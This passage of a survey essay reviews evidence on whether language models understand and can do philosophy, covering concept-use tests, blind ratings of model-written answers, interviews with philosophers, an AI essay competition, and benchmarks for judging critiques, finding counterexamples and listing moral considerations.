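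Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, then tested how well the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether an example fitted the concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper gives this rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) They failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met certain constraints, and equally often when asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

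When models had to pass a stricter entry test, by classifying several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, they did only modestly better on further questions.

In another experiment, researchers had a model write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. A consistent model could still be wrong, because it could misunderstand a concept in the same way each time. But a model that often rejects its own examples does not have a firm grasp of the concept.

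The study is weakest on how people would perform. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't test people on the same tasks. The post also halves all three failure rates because it says the researchers had doubled them, but they had doubled only the one for classification. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about people with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people who can *define* a concept make them. Some of the tasks were also fiddly. One asked for a 3×3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Someone who understood Pareto optimality might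 still get this wrong.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The method is still useful and would suit philosophy. A tester could ask a model to define begging the question, identify arguments that do it, write one and repair another.

### Bad answers despite understanding

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, since a student who understands Kant can still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Hills's list already allows for this distinction, because it concerns what someone can do in the appropriate circumstances.

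Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence. The first is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar both by asking them whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. Similarly, van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model that can't answer a question in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

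Another obstacle is too little computation. A model that has to answer without writing out its reasoning is like a student who has to do long division in their head. Finally, one process inside the network can interfere with another. The small networks that learned arithmetic on a clock face kept making mistakes for a while after they had developed the general method, because the answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

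These explanations can easily become excuses. A defender who blames a failure on an obstacle should identify the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed without it. Poor arithmetic can't explain Grok's answer to the changed Newcomb problem, because Grok got the arithmetic right. Perhaps it needed more time to reason. We could test this by giving it more time, but not by telling it to think carefully about the smaller prize, since that would tell it which detail matters. If it still took one box across many wordings with the extra time, the best explanation would be that it doesn't understand why one-boxers take one box.

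### The same standard for people

Critics sometimes excuse people's mistakes as lapses but treat a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects this double standard to what Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other creatures against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The paper suggests that if we count a model's errors against it, we may have to count people's errors against them too, provided both take the test under similar conditions.

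Testing people and models under similar conditions is difficult. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback for the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a claim that models were worse than people at understanding short English statements. In one item, Mary had kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question was whether, in this context, anyone had kissed Mary. Only "no" counted as correct, although kisses are often mutual. People got 85% of the items right when they could reread the statement while answering, but only 73% when they couldn't. GPT-4 got 81% of the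 items right, and the newer model o1 got all of them right.

The version with rereading seems a fairer comparison, because a language model can use every word of the statement while it answers. Goldberg and colleagues, however, regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension. When people could reread, they did slightly better than GPT-4 but not better than o1.

The study by Kilov and colleagues also gave people an advantage. For each scenario, the researchers used the best of several people's answers but the first answer from each model. They did this partly to exclude answers of one or two words, and it makes sense for comparing models with thoughtful people, but it doesn't show whether a model is worse than a typical person. They also found that professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new scenarios. Since members of the public were the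 judges, the philosophers' answers may have been better without the judges noticing.

A test can also be unfair if it requires a model to think as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. If a network has a general method for adding numbers, it can add, even if no person adds that way. Block would agree, although he thinks inner processes matter. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but process information very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He denies that his lookup machine is intelligent because it has no general method, only a stored reply for each occasion. So when researchers use probes and interventions to study how a model reaches a verdict, they should ask whether its method works on new cases, not whether it resembles a philosopher's.

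### How much a test should change our minds

Passing or failing a test doesn't prove whether a model understands an argument, but some tests are much better evidence than others. Suppose we are 20% confident that a model understands an argument, and think that otherwise it has memorised what people say about it. We give it a familiar test, which a model that understands would pass 90% of the time and a model that has memorised would pass 60% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 20 understand the argument and 18 of those pass. The other 80 have memorised, and 48 of them pass. Of the 66 that pass, 18 understand the argument, so a pass should raise our confidence only from 20% to about 27%.

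Now suppose we write a new test that models relying on memorisation would pass only 20% of the time. Of the models that understand, the same 18 pass, but only 16 of the others do. A pass now raises our confidence that a model understands to 18/34, or about 53%. The model's performance is equally good on both tests, but the new test gives better evidence because memorising is less likely to produce a pass.

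If a model failed the new test, our confidence that it understands the argument would drop to about 3%, since only 2 of the 66 models that fail understand it. But if a confusing format made half the models that understand fail, and didn't affect the others, a failure would lower our confidence only to about 14%. Testers therefore have to remove such obstacles before they can treat a failure as strong evidence that a model doesn't understand.

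Passing a second new test would raise our confidence from 53% to about 84% if the tests are independent. If the same article answers two questions, the questions are not independent, because a model that has memorised the article will pass both. A high score on hundreds of familiar questions may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

The numbers here are invented, and in practice it is hard to estimate how often a model could pass without understanding. Understanding also comes in degrees, and a model could pass without it in other ways, such as by using shallow patterns. But the example shows why critics need to ask how likely it is that a model passed without understanding. It is always possible, because Block's machine would pass every test without understanding anything.

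### Evidence for each claim

Block's machine would even have philosophical skill, because skill doesn't depend on how the machine produces its answers. So good work on new problems is direct evidence of skill, but only indirect evidence of understanding.

Knowledge is harder to test for, because someone has to find out whether the answer is true. Knowledge also may not require understanding. If Emily tells Peter why plagiarism is wrong, he can know why just by trusting her. A model could perhaps gain philosophical knowledge from its training text in the same way, but philosophers disagree so much that it is hard to say which of them a model should rely on.

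| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has philosophical skill | Experts who don't know who wrote them rate its arguments, objections and repairs on new topics as good | Its work is good only on topics that philosophers have already discussed at length |
| The model has philosophical understanding | Its verdicts change when the reasons for them change and stay the same when only the wording does; altering its internal representation of a reason alters its verdict | It states a principle correctly but misapplies it in similar cases, even with a clear format and enough time to reason |
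| The model has philosophical knowledge | An independent check shows that its answer is true, and it gives that answer because of good reasons or a reliable source | Training that offers no new reason changes its answer, as happened when Kimi played games against itself |

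## Can philosophers tell machine-written philosophy from their own?

If a model has philosophical skill, experts who don't know who wrote its arguments should rate them as good. Only a few small studies have come close to testing this. One asked readers to pick out the human's answer, and another asked readers to rate each answer's quality. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, because readers can mistake a muddled paragraph for a human philosopher's or find an excellent one too tidy to be human.

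### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

The best-known experiment of this kind used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained it further on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Readers saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing at random would succeed 20% of the time.

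The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part were right 51% of the time. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%. Another 98 people with no special background answered five questions each and averaged 1.20 right, or 24%, barely better than guessing.

Even the experts' 51% includes some lucky guesses. They would have scored about 51% if they had recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed at random the rest of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). On the same assumption, the people with no special background recognised his answer only about 5% of the time.

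Schwitzgebel and colleagues cautioned that the experiment was not a Turing test, that it covered only short answers, and that the model had no philosophical opinions of its own. In a Turing test, readers could have asked follow-up questions. Length matters because a model can keep up Dennett's tone and favourite themes for a paragraph without being able to develop an argument over twenty pages.

The experiment also measured how much the answers sounded like Dennett, not how good they were. Readers should have found it easy to rule out a brilliant answer that Dennett would never have given. The model had trained on his books, so its best answers may have restated his own arguments, much as Block's chess player Jones seems brilliant by copying grandmasters' moves. GPT-3 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of what models can do today. But it shows that even a weak model could imitate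 a philosopher well enough to mislead people who knew his work.

### Three years of blind ratings

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues studied the quality of answers to philosophical questions instead. They interviewed 16 philosophy students and scholars in China every year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers.

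Each participant submitted at least two questions that they thought would best distinguish a person from a machine, and the whole group reviewed the list. Eleven philosophy professors then answered one question each, assigned at random, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality, using a scoring guide they had written together.

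| Year | Model | Model's average score | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The same eleven professors also scored higher than before, perhaps because the questions were easier or the raters more generous. The gap between the two scores is therefore a better guide than either score alone, and it went from 0.60 in the professors' favour to 0.44 in the model's. In 2025 the model led on all six qualities, by the most for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and the least for originality (3.8 against 3.6).

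In the interviews, the same people became more certain that the models could not really do philosophy. In 2023 most knew little about the technology and disliked it, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most accepted it as an assistant for tasks such as sorting through philosophers' definitions of the sublime. By 2025 they were objecting on principle. A professor of metaphysics granted that a model could analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself" (reality as it is apart from our experience of it), but doubted that it could feel cut off from that reality, as people do when life frustrates them. A master's student who had attacked a model's argument for free will complained that the model only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

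The study is very small. In 2023 only four of the 16 raters were professors and nine were students, and some of the 16 later dropped out. Meng and colleagues report no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance. With at most eleven human answers a year, a lead of 0.2 for originality could easily have disappeared if different professors had taken part.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the professors. Questions were assigned at random, so a logician could have been asked about aesthetics, and participants received only 40 yuan a year, less than $6. Professors do their best work in papers that take months, on subjects they have studied for years, while models are trained to write clear short answers about almost anything. On the other hand, the participants had picked questions they expected a machine to struggle with, and much stronger models have come out since GPT-4.5.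 The study is decent evidence that by 2025 a model could write better short answers than professors produced on request, but weak evidence that the model was more original.

### Did the philosophers move the goalposts?

A later version of the study, published in 2026, describes the mismatch between the interviews and the ratings as a failure to update beliefs about the machine as its performance improved. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that it could be "defensive goalpost-moving and stubborn inconsistency", with philosophers raising the standard for real philosophy whenever a machine is about to meet it. Meng and her co-authors suggest more charitably that the machines made participants think harder about what philosophy is, and that participants came to put more weight on lived experience, judgements of value and the willingness to question one's own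 assumptions. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

The demand for lived experience isn't new. In 1980, when no program could give perfect answers, Searle was already arguing that such answers would not show understanding. A participant can also consistently think that an anonymous answer is deep and that real philosophy requires someone to whom the question matters. Learning the scores would give that participant no reason to change either view.

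The participants' claims about originality are harder to defend. They told the interviewers that the models lacked originality, but in the blind ratings they scored the model higher on it than they scored the professors. Either the model was more original than they thought, or their ratings were a poor measure of originality. The second explanation is plausible. One doctoral student remarked that a model's ideas can sound novel at first but turn out to be concepts combined because they often appear together. Someone reading a short answer quickly might not notice this. Researchers could check by giving raters enough time to search for earlier versions of each idea.

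Researchers could also test the other complaints about what models do. They could check whether a model questions assumptions by giving it questions that rest on a false one and seeing whether it objects. They could check whether it can defend a view by letting a philosopher argue with it for an hour. The blind ratings did not test whether a model could defend a view, because the researchers started a new session for every question.

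The participants may also have kept their views because they credited people with the model's best work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that people who love AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. Part of its evidence is an experiment by Porter and Machery that used five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. In it, 230 people rated the poems without being told who wrote them, then guessed whether each was by a person or a program. If philosophers do the same, they will assume that professors wrote the good anonymous answers. Their opinion of the model will then stay low however good it gets, unless someone tells them afterwards which of the answers they praised were the model's.

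### Are the models useful to think with?

Philosophers may also judge a model by whether talking to it improves their own thinking. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments. Those who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some thought the models useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought the models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking. The philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

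One complaint was that the models presented every side of a question without judging between them, and answered objections with vague statements or effusive apologies. Several philosophers found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. The models also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so each discussion had to start from the beginning.

The other complaint was that the models were passive and incurious. Philosophers often begin with a vague sense that something is wrong and need another person to help them find out what. A good colleague might say "I'm puzzled, how could that be?" and take the discussion somewhere unexpected. The models just gave finished answers to the questions they were asked, and one philosopher said the only conversation you could have with one was "like an interview".

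Ye and colleagues summarised these complaints as a lack of selfhood and a lack of initiative. A good book has selfhood because it defends a definite view, but it lacks initiative because it can't ask its readers what they think.

The complaint about neutrality is mostly out of date. Recent models will pick a side, as their answers to Newcomb's problem showed. But a firm opinion is not enough to make a model good to argue with. Grok's fixed verdict on the changed puzzle was no more helpful than giving in to every objection. The philosophers wanted a model that changes its mind if and only if it hears a good reason.

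Developers also chose some of the blandness. The philosopher Peter Singer said that a chatbot built to imitate him got nothing "really wrong", but agreed that it was less confrontational than he is. In BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025), the chatbot's maker explains that he had deliberately instructed it to be friendly. A developer could just as easily instruct a chatbot to look for the weakest step in whatever the user says. So the blandness of the 2024 models was not good evidence about what neural networks can do.

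Many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations, which answers the complaint about memory, but *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) warns that a personalised assistant tends to echo the user's ideas. It also argues that an ordinary assistant hides the choices behind its answer, such as which sense of "freedom" it assumed, while one built to represent many views just lists answers. In the study, people wrote philosophy essays with ChatGPT, using GPT-5 series models, then revised them with a system the researchers had designed to lay out these choices. They often made substantial changes. This suggests that ChatGPT had left important alternatives unexplored, although people often improve a draft when they return to it, whatever tool they use.

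Philosophers still disagree about whether AI writing is worth reading. In February 2026, Daniel Weltman wrote in the comments on Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* that, apart from computer code, he had never read anything by an AI that was much better than a waste of time. Another commenter compared the latest models to an expert private tutor with endless patience. When Weltman asked for an example, the philosopher Eric Steinhart described asking GPT-5 which parts of a physicist's research programme were established science and which were speculation. Steinhart went back to the physicist's papers and was satisfied that the model had not made things up.

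That is impressive, but it shows a model explaining something. The philosophers in 2024 had already accepted that models could help people get to know a topic. They complained that models didn't help them work out their own ideas, and a good explanation of physics doesn't show that this has changed.

Philosophers increasingly use the models in their work. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. He investigated because published papers he was reading had begun to have an "AI smell". The estimate doesn't show that models have become good at helping philosophers think, since an author can use one only to polish sentences.

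The complaint about initiative has therefore held up better than the one about neutrality. Chatbots still mostly wait for a question, but AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do more on their own. In October 2026, an agent called Clips emailed the editor of Daily Nous about entering a philosophy competition.

### A competition for machines

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, organised the AI Philosophy Competition with money from Forethought. The competition aims "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*) in a way that philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

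AI had to write most of each essay, although the rules allowed some human guidance. Entrants had to submit a report explaining how they produced each essay. The three best essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods. AI agents could enter, but each needed a human custodian to give a real name and email address. This rule caused trouble for Clips, which had already produced an essay of about 2,300 words.

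The judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Daniel Greco and Matthew Mandelkern, are much better qualified than the raters in most studies, and a whole essay is a harder test for a model than a paragraph. If the judges think the winning essay is as good as a paper in a leading journal, that will be strong evidence that a model can produce good philosophy with some help. But an essay could win just by being better than the other entries, so the judges' comments on its quality will matter more than the ranking.

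The judges also know that AI wrote most of every essay, so some might look harder for mistakes, while others might be impressed that a machine could do it at all. Because there are no human essays in the pile, nobody will find out whether the judges could have told them from the AI-written ones. The article by Claude that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in July 2026 doesn't show whether philosophers can tell the difference either, because the journal knew how it had been written, as Svensson (2026) notes in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*

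A win would also be better evidence of a model's best work than of its usual work. If only one in 100 of a model's essays is good, someone who generates 200 has about an 87% chance of getting at least one good one. They still have to recognise it, and if they do this themselves, some of the philosophical skill is theirs. If the model picks out the essay, the win is much better evidence of the model's skill. The methodology reports should help the judges tell these cases apart, provided entrants describe honestly how many essays they threw away and what they told the model to change. Graded tests of argument are more useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same task.

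Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind. Entrants may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. That keeps the judges from favouring or punishing AI, but the winner might have used a model for everything or for nothing. A better test of the models would mix essays by AI with unpublished essays by philosophers, hide who wrote which, and ask the judges to rate each essay and guess whether AI or a philosopher wrote it.

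In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition*, Brian Leiter raises a different worry about the competition. He calls the judges good but says they lean towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. He foresees that the judges may find the essays poor, or they may find AI-assisted formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study rational belief, as good as unassisted work, in which case, he jokes, departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

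Technical specialists may be harder to fool, since they can spot an invalid proof that other philosophers would miss. But Leiter is right that their specialities limit what we could conclude from a win. Entrants could write about anything, and some will have chosen topics to suit the judges. Proofs and calculations are also closer to the checkable tasks that models practise in post-training. So a prize for an essay in formal epistemology would be little evidence about whether models can write well about grief or beauty. An excellent essay on either subject would be more surprising, and the competition would need judges who know that subject to recognise it.

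## How well do language models judge, attack and repair arguments?

A good essay requires many skills at once, so winning an essay prize would not show which of those skills a model has. Other researchers have tested the skills separately by asking models to judge objections, find counterexamples, repair definitions, pick out what matters in a moral problem, and predict what philosophers and judges think.

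### Judging objections

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) grades models on how well they judge arguments rather than on whether they favour the right moral theory, because philosophers don't agree on which theory is right. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is fair if Alice ignored the problem, and nearly irrelevant if she said she was only discussing finite cases.

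The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text, how much damage it did and whether its claims were true. They then gave it an overall score.

One text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible:

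1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, just as "Tom believes the Earth is flat" makes no claim about the shape of the Earth. Another critique is that the problem lies in premise 2, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

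Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It correctly identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but wrote that the belief contains a hidden "ought". This standard objection to arguments of this kind is often right, so Opus 4 may have recognised it without checking whether it applied to this premise. Cooper and colleagues call the mistake fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Putting examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

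The researchers scored a model by comparing its ranking of the critiques of a text with a human rater's. The error is larger when a model misorders a good critique and a poor one than when it misorders two poor ones. Suppose the rater gives three critiques 1, 0.3 and 0, which makes three pairs to compare. A model that swaps the bottom two has an error of 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1, and one that swaps the top two has an error of 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.23.

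On these measures, generally more capable models also judged arguments better, but the reasoning modes that help so much in mathematics usually made no difference. Perhaps this is because developers train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, and the methods that work on them don't help much with objections. The 2026 Conceptual Reasoning Index showed that newer models have not closed the gap either.

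The dataset's two main weaknesses are that Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and that the ranking of models relies on her ratings alone. A model that disagreed with her for good reasons would therefore lose points. But other raters often agreed with her on overall scores. Four people rated a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates. Their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35.

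The other weakness is that a model could score well by recognising from the writing style who wrote a critique. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Researchers could test this by rewriting all the critiques in the same style and seeing whether the models' scores fall.

### Attacking and repairing definitions

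Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether someone should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test definitions this way. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, neighbour, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model attacked the definition with a counterexample, another copy repaired it, and the process repeated with the new definition.

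For example, one definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game when this person plays it, so the definition is too narrow. All five human raters and Claude Opus 4.5, an automated judge, accepted this counterexample.

The model must then repair the definition. The instructions forbade merely listing exceptions, so it couldn't add "or poker". It could instead define a game as an activity with rules in which people try to reach a goal (an illustrative wording). This definition covers the poker player, but it can be attacked in turn.

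Another counterexample from the models was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus 4.5 accepted it on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists count make-believe as a game. Four of the five human raters rejected it because they thought make-believe without rules isn't a game. If they were right, a repair that included such make-believe would make the definition worse.

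Opus 4.5 generally accepted too many counterexamples. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had written. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%.

Long chains of attack and repair did not help. In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95. By Opus's ratings, they became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. When Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, it judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the second half. People would probably have accepted fewer.

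The share more likely fell because the models ran out of good attacks than because the definitions had no flaws left to attack. If the definitions had become that good, their accuracy should have kept rising, and it did not.

The prompt made this worse by asking for a counterexample in every round, whether or not there was a good one, and then for a repair. A philosopher could say "I can't think of one" or "that isn't a counterexample", but the models had to keep revising definitions even when the objections failed. They also undid some changes and then made them again. In the definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, came and went about four times per chain. Models that could see the whole chain did no better than models that saw only the latest definition.

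The study also didn't have philosophers produce counterexamples under the same conditions, so we don't know whether the raters would have accepted many more than 32% of theirs. People might not have produced good definitions after fifty rounds either. Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his main example of a word whose instances have no single feature in common, and if he was right, no short definition of it will work. The bad counterexamples are better evidence against the models than the long definitions are, because a competent philosopher can see that an objection fails even when nobody has a good definition.

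### Finding moral reasons

The earlier study of moral competence by Kilov and colleagues broke moral reasoning into five tasks: picking out what matters, weighing it, saying why it matters, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. It tested six models that are now old: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A group of 590 people, none of them professional philosophers, compared pairs of answers to 12 scenarios from published work.

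GPT-4o did best, beating the human answers on four of the five tasks, but its lead was small. Its result for picking out what matters implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. People also didn't agree strongly about which answers were better. On average 72% sided with the majority, while random choices would have produced a little over 60%. The models did better at listing things than at reasoning about them. Four of the six beat the human answers at picking out what matters, but only GPT-4o beat them at saying why it matters, and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion.

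Kilov and colleagues think the hardest part of the task is picking out the important facts, and that the published scenarios left out most of the irrelevant ones. In their view, this is why three of the models fell behind people once irrelevant facts hid the important ones. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street notices the injury and ignores the day of the week and the lighting, but a typical test scenario doesn't include those irrelevant details.

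This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to give moral advice about real situations. It matters less for much of moral philosophy, because philosophers also leave out irrelevant details when they invent a case. A model that discusses the runaway trolley well could still be bad at noticing that someone's colleague is being bullied.

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended the models against the findings of another. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. Even the best models' answers covered surprisingly few of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar asked models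 to write checklists too, and used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge how much of the philosophers' checklists the models' checklists covered.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist | Philosophers' points covered by its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
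| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant moral considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small and very old model, did better on this test than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the test may be too easy. A list of general points about honesty, harm and the people affected would cover part of almost any philosopher's list, especially if the automated judge is as generous as Opus 4.5 was about counterexamples. Researchers could check this by comparing each checklist with the philosophers' list for a different dilemma. If Mistral's checklist for a case about a doctor also covered most of the points about a landlord, the 86% would be very weak evidence that the model knows the considerations relevant to each case.

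The essay scores separate the large models from the small ones much better, and writing an essay is closer to what philosophers do. Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores are too low, because 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that rubrics should be general. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the rubrics to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

They also found that for every consideration that appeared only in the philosophers' lists, at least 2.26 appeared only in the models' checklists. This shows that the philosophers missed some considerations, but as Zhu and Lazar say, moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many as possible. Their results are good evidence that models can list moral considerations, but much weaker evidence that models can tell which ones should decide the case.

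### Predicting what philosophers and judges think

Someone who understands a philosophical debate should have some idea which views tend to go together and how much people who share one view still disagree about the others. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested models on both. They gave the models profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including what they specialise in and where and when they got their doctorates, and asked the models to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

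The models made philosophers look much more alike than they are. Answers were coded from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", and the variance for each question measures how spread out they were. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models, so it was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high for the real philosophers. Shi and Haupt report a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6 on their project page, which uses a different rule for coding questions with several options.

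The models' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. Suppose that out of 100 philosophers, 50 are physicalists, who think that everything about the mind is physical. Of these, 40 are atheists, and so are 25 of the other 50. The correlation between the two views is about 0.31, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that each view perfectly predicts the other. Now suppose a model predicts that all 50 physicalists are atheists, along with 15 of the others. The totals are still correct, at 50 physicalists and 65 atheists, but the correlation is now about 0.73, an error that someone checking only the totals would miss.

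The real models made mistakes like this about specialists. According to Shi and Haupt's averages, they predicted that specialists in ancient philosophy would be 69 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The real difference was about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The models apparently treated studying Aristotle as a sign of agreeing with him.

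Part of the problem may be that Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most likely answer every time. If 60% of the philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, even a model that had the exact figure would predict that all of them do. It would be fairer to have the models give each answer with the probability they assign to it. But this doesn't explain the result for specialists in ancient philosophy very well, because with a real difference of 2 points, the most likely answer would usually be the same for specialists and everyone else.

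Shi and Haupt trained one version of Llama on real answers from an earlier survey. Its correlations became more like the philosophers', but its variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, so it made philosophers look even more alike.

A model can be bad at predicting what philosophers believe and still be good at philosophy, just as a philosopher can be bad at guessing colleagues' opinions. But a model that treats certain views as inseparable might wrongly judge an unusual combination contradictory. For example, atheism doesn't commit anyone to physicalism, even if most atheists are physicalists.

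*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test, LePhilBench, about US Supreme Court justices. Justices who read the same law can reach opposite decisions because they disagree about what law is. Legal positivists, for example, think that what the law is depends on what people have enacted or decided, while natural lawyers think it depends partly on what is morally right. The researchers chose 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and three annotators trained in law labelled every opinion on 14 contrasts like this one. The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them nearly as often.

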